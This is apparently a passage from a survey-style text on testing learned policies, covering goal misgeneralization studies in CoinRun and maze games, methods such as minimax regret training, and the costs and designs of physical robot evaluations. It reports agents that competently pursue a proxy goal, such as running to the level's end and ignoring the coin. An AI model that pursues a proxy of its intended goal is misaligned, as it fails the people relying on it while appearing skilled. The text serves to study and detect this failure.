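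*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to a set of 16 games called Procgen. Training on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In some games the gap was small only because the agents also played badly in training.

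The Procgen team also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, advancing them to the next level after each success. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested agents on extrapolation as well as interpolation. New CoinRun levels test only interpolation, because the coin always lies at the far right even though the layout changes.

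### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They used 100,000 levels, far more than needed to close the gap between training and test performance in this game. Each training run took about 30 GPU hours. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

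This competent pursuit of the wrong goal is called goal misgeneralization. The reward function was correct, since it gave reward only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, and another goal that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. Adding more ordinary levels to training therefore doesn't protect against it. The extra levels make the agent better at reaching the end of the level, whichever goal it has learned.

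Placing the coin at a random spot in just 2% of training levels made agents miss it far less often in the test, and doing so in more levels reduced misses further.

The team found related failures in three other settings:

- **Cheese in a corner.** A mouse learned to find cheese that always lay in the upper right corner of a maze. With the cheese elsewhere, it still went to the corner. The team then trained agents with the cheese at random spots within a region around that corner. Generalization improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, although the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese.
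- **A yellow line.** An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze. The test offered a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials (the Wilson interval is 81% to 94%). Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the developers meant lines or yellow things, which the training reward didn't specify.
- **Keys and chests.** An agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one. The agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

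### Which levels carry evidence

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a skilled CoinRun agent has learned to reach the coin or to reach the end. The two possibilities predict the following:

| | Agent has learned "reach the coin" | Agent has learned "reach the end" |
|---|---|---|
| **Coin at the end** | Reaches the end and gets the coin | Reaches the end and gets the coin |
| **Coin elsewhere** | Goes to the coin | Runs to the end, perhaps touching the coin on the way |

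When the coin is at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin behaves the same way as an agent that seeks the end. The 97.8% success rate on new levels in the original CoinRun study is therefore good evidence that the agents were skilled, but it gives no evidence about which goal they had learned. Testing that requires levels where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $x_i$ be the outcome on level $i$. The odds that the agent has learned "end" rather than "coin" are

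$$\frac{P(\text{end} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(\text{coin} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = \frac{P(\text{end})}{P(\text{coin})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{end})}{P(x_i \mid \text{coin})}$$

On an ordinary level, equally skilled agents succeed equally often whichever goal they have learned. Each result therefore multiplies the odds between the possible goals by 1, so even a million such levels leave the odds unchanged.

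Suppose the coin is placed at random, and that a coin-seeking agent then gets it 95% of the time while an end-seeking agent touches it by accident 55% of the time. If the agent gets the coin on six levels out of ten, the odds that it is seeking the end rather than the coin rise by a factor of about 250. Ten rollouts are enough here because the tester chose levels where the two goals lead to different behavior.

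Placing the coin deliberately separates the two goals even better than placing it at random. If the coin lies up a side branch where an end-seeking agent would touch it only 5% of the time, seeing the tested agent collect it on a single level multiplies the odds that it seeks the coin rather than the end by 19. Random placement is better for estimating an average success rate, but it wastes rollouts on levels where the coin lies on the way to the end.

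Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal version of the rule. Let $R$ be the intended goal, $\tilde{R}$ a correlate of it (a *proxy goal*, which has nothing to do with proxy measures), and $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$ under goal $R$. A level is *non-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

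A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the correlate falls short on the intended goal, and non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the correlate is also best for the intended goal. Moving the coin doesn't make a level distinguishing if the coin lands on the only route to the end.

The same rule applies to the table-clearing arm. If the dirty plates in the laboratory were always on the side of the table nearest the sink, the arm may have learned to pick up whatever is nearest the sink rather than whatever is dirty. Testing it in 200 homes with the same arrangement would not show which it learned. Testing it on a few tables with a clean plate near the sink and a dirty one at the far end probably would.

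### A wrong goal or a lack of skill

The calculation above assumed a skilled agent. A less skilled agent that heads for the coin but often dies on the way could also collect six coins out of ten. Dying and running past the coin both earn zero reward, so the reward alone can't distinguish them.

A wrong goal can also look like partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on *CoinRun* levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin on 59.13% of them, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a crude policy that just moved right, sometimes jumping.

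With 50,000 levels, the difference of 3.6 points is far too large to be luck, but it doesn't show that the agent was aiming for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may have been better at avoiding monsters and pits, and so have run into more coins by accident. When they watched its behaviour to check, they saw that on one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

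A tester therefore has to record more than the reward. Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They counted a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end, and they measured these failures on levels like those in training. They counted goal misgeneralization when the agent missed the coin but reached the end of a test level. They also calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, as a baseline for accidental contact.

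They went on to propose a definition that doesn't require the tester to name the wrong goal. It compares two explanations of a recorded path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The probability $p_{\text{agt}}$ is how likely the path is if the policy pursues some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals with prior weights $\eta(R)$, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is how likely the path is under simple fixed rules $d$ with no goal. Low reward and $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$ together indicate that the policy is pursuing a wrong goal.

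In a small grid world, the team scripted both kinds of failure. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location received a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorized route received 0.07. The definition worked as intended there, but the sums quickly become too large to compute in complicated environments, and sensible prior weights for goals are hard to choose. For most purposes, watching where the agent goes is more practical.

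If an agent's uncertainty rose whenever it met a misplaced coin, developers could monitor that uncertainty instead of designing special levels, which would take less work. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on 1,000 CoinRun levels in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. When an agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, an expert policy chose the next action.

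Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked for it at the far wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked clearly better than asking based on any of five uncertainty measures computed from the agent's action probabilities, and about as well as using a separate anomaly detector.

The team then trained two policies on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one that used raw images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin. For an agent like this, a low uncertainty score in a new environment is no evidence that its goal is the right one.

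### When nobody suspects the correlate

All these tests depend on the developer suspecting the right correlate. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected that its position mattered, and a developer without that suspicion won't think of the test. Even a good guess may leave several explanations possible. In CoinRun, the wall is at the end of the level, so moving the coin elsewhere doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the wall or for the end of the level.

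Langosco and colleagues needed a further experiment to tell whether the policy had learned to reach the end wall or to move right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the policy had learned to move right. The *critic*, a second network trained alongside the policy to estimate future reward, had learned a different correlate. It gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

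A tester can use a language model to suggest correlates. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the cheese maze with sample rollouts and asked how the training setup might fail. In 80% of queries, it identified the cheese and its location as indistinguishable. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the prompt asked specifically about goal generalization, the maze is simple, and the model's training data may have included the published example. A tester would also have to check each of the other possible flaws it listed.

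Armstrong and colleagues instead had their agent explore 50 levels with the coin moved, without any reward information. An algorithm then proposed two reward functions that both fitted the original training data, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end of the level. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training, the agent got the coin on 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. The algorithm is proprietary to the lead author's company, so outsiders can't easily check the result. The algorithm also needs sample levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour.

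Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary search for such levels during training. The adversary looks for levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible expected return and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that follows the correlate everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average, it can end with this policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if 1% of the levels are distinguishing, a mouse that always runs to the corner can come within 0.01 of the best possible average.

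*Minimax regret* training instead aims for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If the mouse always ran to the corner, the adversary would choose only levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's regret would be high. A policy that can see the whole level can, in principle, achieve zero regret on every level. If training gets its worst-case regret down to $\varepsilon$, its average regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after training.

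This theorem is about ideal training, but in practice the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. The team tested this in three grid-world mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels (*domain randomization*) needed about 10% to generalize correctly in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, one of the two that needed about 10%, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with less.

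The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so the practical version of the method uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. If the agent has never done well on the distinguishing levels, its estimated regret on them is low, and the adversary does not select them. In the keys-and-chests maze, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used this estimate. When the team supplied the true best return, the same adversary succeeded at every positive share they tested.

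When the mix contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the adversary could create some by editing existing levels. So the developer has to let the position of the cheese vary, but doesn't have to suspect that the policy might learn to seek the corner. The reward must also be correct in the rare levels that the adversary finds, which the paper assumes.

A tester could use the same kind of search on a finished policy, though high regret could again come from either a lack of skill or a wrong goal. The search also takes a great many rollouts, so methods that adaptively choose test conditions for robots have to work with far fewer trials.

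### From small games to large systems

A test can't separate two goals that predict the same behaviour in every tested environment, whether the policy is a small maze-runner or a large language model. Langosco and colleagues showed that this problem can arise in practice, even with a correct reward and plenty of varied training.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, while one of the mazes needed random placement in about 10%. Neither figure is a recommendation for robots.

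We also can't predict from the games which correlate a new system will learn. The agent trained on yellow lines favoured colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used mazes, image-processing networks and the same training algorithm, but their agents usually generalized by shape, and crosses had the strongest effect.

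Brown and Young's study shows how much data games can provide. They trained 298 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 rollouts for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first, if either. The total was 8.2 million rollouts, which would take the table-clearing arm 47 years.

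Most of these test mazes forced a choice that training had left open, yet the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Features of an agent's first goal also still influenced its choices after it was trained on a second goal, even if the second goal didn't share them.

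This suggests a different proxy measure, which predicts an agent's choices from its training, before anyone runs it. Brown and Young built a model that does this. It tracks ten numbers per agent and simulates how each stage of training changes them, using 57 constants fitted across all agents. When they fitted it only on agents with one training stage, it still predicted the choices of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well, so the model may not yet capture the effect of order very well.

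Developers train frontier AI systems in several stages, and this work is motivated by the possibility that later stages don't erase what earlier ones taught. The evidence so far comes from one network design and one training algorithm, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. That is a natural assumption for red crosses and blue rings, but Brown and Young caution that it may not hold for more complicated goals.

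## Trials on physical robots in unfamiliar settings

Physical robots take far longer to test than maze-running programs, largely because a person has to prepare and judge each rollout. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) measured 14.8 rollouts an hour with one operator at one robot, or about four minutes per rollout. The operator worked for about 2.4 of those minutes.

### A rollout from start to finish

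Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025), in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, describe how operators at the Toyota Research Institute run a trial. If the table-clearing arm went through the same procedure in four minutes, the time might divide like this (the split is a guess that fits Sandhu and colleagues' totals):

1. For the first minute, the operator finds the right plates, glasses and clutter and puts them roughly in place.
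2. For the next half minute, the operator matches the starting state. A screen shows the live camera image on top of a picture of the intended scene, and the operator nudges each object until the two line up.
3. For a little over a minute and a half, the arm works and the operator watches. The operator ends the rollout when the arm succeeds, does something dangerous or gets stuck.
4. In the remaining time, just under a minute, the operator answers yes-or-no questions about what the arm did, records success or failure, and clears up for the next start.

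Mistakes happen in the first two steps. Operators put an object in the wrong place, pick a similar but wrong one, or forget one. When the picture comes from a different robot station, software has to warp it to fit, which works near the table surface but distorts tall objects, so a wine glass would be harder to line up than a plate. Crowded scenes, cloth, food and liquids are especially laborious to set up, and some items, such as an apple the robot has sliced, have to be replaced before the next rollout.

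The rule for ending a rollout affects the success rate, so two laboratories with different rules could report different rates for the same policy. The Toyota operators let a struggling robot carry on because each set-up takes so much effort, and this gives the robot time to recover from mistakes. The team's simulator stops every rollout at a fixed time. On one task, turning a mug the right way up, policies did better on the real robot than in simulation. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real rollouts, the real success rate dropped to a similar level.

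Adding robots speeds up only the part of a trial in which the robot does the task. Two arms can clear two tables at once, but someone still has to lay both tables, check both starting states and judge both results. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), the operators' time for testing six policies rose roughly in proportion to the number of tasks or trials. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes a set of cheap arms that run side by side under light supervision. Resetting the scene is still the main manual step in this setup, and it limits how many arms one person can look after.

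Standard scenes make each rollout quicker. In *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with fixed tasks, operators completed 180 real rollouts on 18 tasks in 202 minutes, including resets, or just over a minute each. They ran each task ten times in a row with a standard reset procedure. A test in unfamiliar homes doesn't have this time saving, and someone also has to move the robot.

### Blind trials with matched starting states

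Barreiros and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks makes a robot policy more robust. They trained one general policy on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, then *fine-tuned* copies of it by training each copy further on a single task. They compared these copies with policies trained from scratch on one task.

The team ran 1,800 real rollouts, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition, and grouped them into bundles. In each bundle, the operator ran every policy once from the same starting state, in random order, without knowing which policy was which. Because of this grouping, any change in the light during the afternoon affected all the policies about equally. Keeping the operator blind matters because the operator decides when a robot is stuck, and someone who expects the new policy to do better might give it more time.

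To check the scoring, a separate group of people reviewed about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts, including some from earlier rounds of testing. They disagreed with the original record of success or failure in 2.31% of cases, and with the answers to the detailed questions in 6.25%. A 2.31% disagreement rate amounts to about one outcome in a set of 50 rollouts. That is small compared with the 14-point margin of error due to chance when the success rate is near 50% in a set of that size.

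On the real robots, the team tested two kinds of shift. In one, they moved the task to a robot station that had supplied none of the task's fine-tuning data. In the other, they replaced the objects with new ones and added clutter. The simulated shifts mostly changed appearance, through new lighting, textures and camera positions.

The clearest result on shift comes from the simulated trials, which used 200 rollouts per task, policy and condition. The fine-tuned general policy was significantly better than the single-task policy on 3 of 16 tasks under ordinary conditions and on 10 of 16 under shift. Success rates fell on most tasks under shift, and the overall gap between the two kinds of policy widened. An evaluator who tested only under ordinary conditions would have found no clear difference on most tasks and might have deployed the less robust policy.

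The real trials support part of this. With results combined across tasks, the fine-tuned policy was better both with and without shift. On individual tasks, it was significantly better in two of three comparisons under ordinary conditions and two of five under shift, so there is no sign that its advantage grows under shift. This is only weak evidence against the simulated result, because a comparison with 50 rollouts per policy would often miss even a 20-point difference. The evidence that general training helps *more* under shift still comes mainly from simulations and mainly concerns changes in appearance.

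The general policy did worse without fine-tuning. On an unfamiliar station, it was worse than the single-task policies, and with unfamiliar objects the two were statistically indistinguishable.

Shifted conditions aren't always harder. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy stayed in its starting pose throughout 89 of 200 rollouts under ordinary conditions. The team did not see this behaviour under shifted conditions.

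The team chose these shifts after trying many kinds informally, keeping those that were easy to arrange and did not make most attempts fail, so the trials are not a random sample of unfamiliar settings. They also trained each policy only once, so the results do not show how much performance varies between training runs.

After the evaluations, the team found a bug in how they had scaled the general policy's training data. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected policy performed about the same under ordinary conditions and better when conditions shifted. The published results may therefore understate the general policy's robustness, but nobody has rerun the 1,800 rollouts to confirm this.

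### Letting evaluators choose the scene

All the Toyota trials took place at the institute's own stations, and matching the starting states slowed each one. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let evaluators test in different scenes. Its evaluators were recruited at seven academic institutions that already had the same type of robot, an arm on a movable, height-adjustable table.

In each session, a central server picks two policies at random and connects the evaluator to them without revealing their names. The evaluator chooses a scene and a task, writes an instruction for the robot, and runs both policies from nearly the same starting state. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why. The scene only has to stay the same for two rollouts, so nobody has to recreate it in another laboratory.

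The evaluators made 612 such comparisons among seven policies. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The policies' average progress over these rollouts gave a reference ranking.

The simplest way to turn preferences into a ranking is the *Bradley-Terry model*, the same formula that Brown and Young used for their agents' choices between objects. Each policy gets an ability $\theta$ in place of an object's score, and the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is $\sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B)$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. A program looks for the abilities that make the recorded preferences most likely. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B to C two times out of three (2 to 1). The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, or 86%, even if nobody has compared them directly,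 so evaluators don't have to test every pair of policies.

This basic model assumes that all comparisons happen under the same conditions, which is false here. Suppose policy A completes a moderately hard task 70% of the time and policy B 40%. If their results are independent, exactly one of them will succeed in 54% of comparisons. On an easy task, where they succeed 98% and 93% of the time, exactly one will succeed in only 9%. The easy task therefore provides little evidence about which policy is better, but the model gives both tasks the same weight.

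Atreya and colleagues therefore sorted the comparisons into classes $t$ of differing difficulty:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, q_{A,t}\,(1 - q_{B,t}), \qquad q_{A,t} = \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in class $t$, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of that class, and $\psi_{A,t}$ allows for policy A being unusually good or bad at it. A wins when it completes the task and B doesn't, though the full version also allows ties. The program infers the classes from the preferences alone. With the default of 60 classes, it fits more than 500 numbers to 612 comparisons. Penalties keep many of these numbers small, but the individual classes probably don't mean much.

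This method came closest to the reference ranking. The usual fixed protocol, with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per policy, did clearly worse than any ranking from paired comparisons. Atreya and colleagues attribute this to its narrow range of tasks and scenes. The policies had different strengths. Those that generate actions by diffusion did well at sliding and wiping but often failed when the instruction was precise, such as to knock over one particular object. A short list of tasks can therefore easily favour one type of policy, and repeating those tasks doesn't correct the bias.

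The comparison isn't quite fair to the fixed protocol, however, because the reference ranking comes from the same tasks and scenes as the paired comparisons, and 1,224 of its 4,284 rollouts are the paired comparisons themselves. The fixed protocol didn't include those tasks. Some of the paired comparisons' advantage therefore comes from this overlap, and a fairer test would use a third set of tasks as the reference.

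Even so, the variance formula for homes also applies to tasks, which is a separate reason to prefer many tasks to many repeats. About 100 of the paired comparisons, or 200 rollouts, were enough for a good ranking.

In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores, usually because one policy moved more decisively or needed fewer attempts. In one case, both policies closed a drawer most of the way, but one was first diverted by plastic food. Developers who care only about whether the drawer closes can rank policies by average progress. That ranking also agreed well with the reference.

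The evaluators consistently found that the policies coped fairly well with new viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds in these unfamiliar scenes. The policies did best at simple tasks, such as putting an object in a container, and struggled with tools, cloth and instructions with several steps.

The method can't measure how much any single change matters, because moving to a new laboratory changes the table, lighting, objects and camera position all at once. Atreya and colleagues say that the design makes it hard to vary only one of them. Isolating the effect of one change requires smaller controlled tests. The evaluators also chose their own scenes, so the results rank the policies but don't estimate how often any of them would succeed in a randomly chosen home.

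RoboArena and RoboDojo spread out the work of running rollouts, but *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) points out that both keep a person in the loop, so they increase the number of rollouts without reducing the cost of each.

### Replacing the operator

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, automated the two steps that take most of an operator's time, scoring and resetting. They built three scenes with a small robot arm: a sink, a drawer and a cloth. For each task, they prepared two learned components:

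- A success classifier answers a question such as "Is the drawer open?" from a camera image. The team fine-tuned a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text) on about 1,000 example images, which took less than ten minutes to collect.
- A reset policy undoes whatever the tested policy did. The team trained it on about 100 demonstrations, which took less than two hours to record.

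If several resets fail, or a motor doesn't restart, the system messages a person. In one 24-hour run, it completed about 850 rollouts and a person had to intervene three times. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a day of automated testing takes three minutes of human time, compared with about 16 hours to run the same trials by hand. They allow for slow responses, especially at night, which leave about 19 useful hours in the day. Automated trials run slightly more slowly than human-run ones, but they save labour and can continue overnight.

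The automatic test's results closely matched those of human-run tests of six policies on five tasks, with 50 rollouts of each policy on each task. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores lie on a rising straight line, averaged 0.942. The automatic test sometimes ranked two policies in the wrong order. For each policy, the team took the largest gap in human-run scores among the pairs misordered this way, and these gaps averaged only 1.5 percentage points.

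Running robots unattended can make their scores unreliable. When the team tested one policy for eleven hours, its scores began to fall after about eight hours, apparently because the motors had overheated. The system now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours. In a separate check of 50 rollouts, three counted as successes only because the reset had failed. If the task is to put an eggplant in the sink and it is still there from the last attempt, the next policy is scored as successful even if it does nothing.

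The three minutes also leave out set-up, which takes a person one to three hours for each new task. A person needs about 1.4 minutes per rollout by Zhou and colleagues' figures, so automation starts to save labour after roughly 40 to 125 rollouts in the same scene. It therefore suits a developer who tests checkpoint after checkpoint on one drawer, but not someone estimating success across homes, who needs a few rollouts in each of many places.

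AutoEval also keeps the lighting and camera fixed. It doesn't support controlled changes to camera angle, lighting, table texture or distracting objects, which are some of the main things an evaluator would want to vary. Its reset policy and classifier are learned, so an unfamiliar tablecloth could make them fail along with the policy under test. *From Rollout to Reset* describes a more flexible approach that plans each reset from the state in which the tested policy left the scene.

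Sandhu and colleagues tested policies without resetting the scene between tasks. A vision-language model generates a task from the current scene, along with yes-or-no questions for scoring it. The policy attempts the task, a second model answers the questions from the video, and the next task starts from the scene as the policy left it. Each robot completed 23.0 rollouts an hour, up from 14.8 with an operator, and human work fell from four hours to five minutes per 100 rollouts.

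The team compared five policies in this kind of continuous play, with 350 rollouts each, and in a conventional test with 20 tasks and up to 40 rollouts each:

| Policy | Average progress, play | Average progress, conventional | Success rate, play | Success rate, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 38.5% | 54.4% | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| π0.5 | 30.7% | 45.0% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 23.2% | 43.9% | 3.4% | 10.0% |
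| MolmoAct2 | 17.3% | 27.0% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 15.5% | 34.3% | 0.6% | 12.5% |

The two tests ranked the policies by progress in the same order, except that the last two were swapped. The correlation between the play ratings and conventional progress was 0.94, but with only five policies, an approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to nearly 1. Success rates differed a great deal between the tests, and GR00T N1.6 succeeded about twenty times as often in the conventional test as in play. Play can help a developer choose between policies, but its success rates depend on which tasks the model generates.

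The automatic grader is also lenient. It agreed with human graders on 90.7% of 1,454 yes-or-no questions, but about a third of its "yes" answers were wrong. Correcting these errors lowered every policy's score but did not change the policies' ranking.

To keep the robots running without help, Sandhu and colleagues limited each scene to between five and seven objects and put up acrylic barriers so that nothing could roll out of reach. They also barred the model from setting tasks that involve pouring, folding, cutting or pressing buttons. The conventional test included folding a towel and pouring from a cup, so play can't replace it for those tasks.

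Without resets, each policy also affects how hard its own test is. A policy that knocks everything into a corner will face harder scenes afterwards than one that puts things down neatly. The team reduced this problem by comparing rollouts of similar difficulty, but don't claim to have removed it. They recommend using play to screen policies before a human-run test, and say that controlled tests of different starting states are still necessary.

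Play produced enough data to show where the ranking of policies reverses. The team used the results for each type of movement, skill and object to predict how three policies would rank on ten new instructions, then ran 240 rollouts to check. They predicted the full order correctly for nine of the ten instructions. π0.5 beat GR00T N1.7 at placing and sliding objects, while GR00T N1.7 was better at rotating most objects, so the better choice depends on which job the robot will do more often.

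## Choosing which conditions to test

Suppose an evaluator testing the table-clearing arm somewhere new wants to vary five factors (table height, lighting, camera position, type of dish and amount of clutter) and picks five values for each. That makes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. Trying each one once, at four minutes per rollout, would take about 208 hours for a single policy.

### Covering the combinations with few trials

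In the simplest design, the evaluator starts from the ordinary laboratory setting and changes one factor at a time, putting each back before changing the next. With five factors and four alternatives for each, this takes 21 conditions, including the ordinary one. The results are easy to interpret, because if the arm fails only when the light is dim, the dim light is probably the cause. But the evaluator never tries a low table in dim light, so an arm that can handle each alone but not both together will pass.

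A *pairwise* design includes every pair of values from two different factors at least once. There are 250 such pairs (ten pairs of factors, with 25 pairs of values each), and one rollout covers ten of them, so the design needs at least 25 rollouts. Twenty-five are enough if the values of each factor are numbered from 0 to 4 and there is one rollout for each height $i$ and light level $j$, with the other three factors set to the remainders of $i+j$, $i+2j$ and $i+3j$ after division by 5. The values of any two factors then determine $i$ and $j$, so each pair of values occurs exactly once.

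The pairwise design also makes better use of each rollout. Every camera position appears in five rollouts, with the other factors evenly mixed, so two positions can be compared using five results each. Changing one factor at a time takes about the same effort but gives only one result per position. However, when a rollout fails in the pairwise design, any of ten pairs of values could have caused it, and the design covers only 250 of the 1,250 combinations of three values.

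In a *random* design, the evaluator draws each condition by chance. If all combinations are equally likely, 25 draws have a 36% chance of missing any particular pair of values, and it takes 74 draws to reduce that to 5%. If the draws instead follow the frequencies in real homes, the success rate estimates $\mu^*$, which the other two designs can't do directly.

### What factor-by-factor benchmarks have found

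COLOSSEUM, from 2024, was an early benchmark of this kind for robot arms. Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, describe it as a simulated test of one arm on 20 tasks, which mostly changed one factor at a time and was too slow for large samples. Their new version has 28 tasks and 19 kinds of change, runs 200 rollouts for each task and change, and finishes in under half a day.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many policies succeed more than 90% of the time. They varied seven factors and tested ten vision-language-action models, which are policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Averaging the drops they report gives the following:

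| Factor changed | Average drop (points) | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Object layout | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 to 65 |

The ranges are wide partly because the equipment differed. Policies that also had a camera on the robot's wrist performed much better under changed lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three of these policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of rollouts.

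Newer policies don't all have the same weaknesses. The policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded 61% of the time from changed starting poses, 66% with changed cameras and 95% in changed light. The one in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 96% from changed starting poses but only 58% with changed layouts and 61% with changed cameras. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy with one of the better overall scores fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. The camera is a weak point for all three, but an evaluator who assumed the same of the starting pose would be wrong about the policy in *ΔWAM*.

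The ranking of factors also depends on how much the tester changes each one. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera to as much as twice its normal distance, and there is no obvious way to tell whether that is a bigger change than replacing a wooden table with a tiled one. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their real-arm trials in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. Object position mattered most, camera position slightly less and table height least, but they had moved the objects by about six inches, the camera by two and a half feet and the table by one inch. A sensible remedy is to vary each factor across the range the robot will meet in use.

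Some changes make a task easier. Morgan and colleagues found that enlarging the object often raised the success rate, since a bigger banana is easier to scoop up.

A small drop can also mean that the policy makes little use of the input being changed, rather than that it handles the change well. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the stronger policies in LIBERO-Plus, lost only 16 points when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions. When they removed the instructions altogether, its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell significantly only on the longest tasks. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the policy tended to carry out the original task.

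Rewording an instruction doesn't change the right action, so a policy that ignores instructions can pass the test. Asking for the tomato sauce is informative because it does change the right action, as moving the coin does in CoinRun. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes similar failures on LIBERO-PRO, another extension of LIBERO, where a policy given a new task performed the one it had trained on. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), policies still grasped objects competently but often chose the wrong one when location no longer indicated which object was correct.

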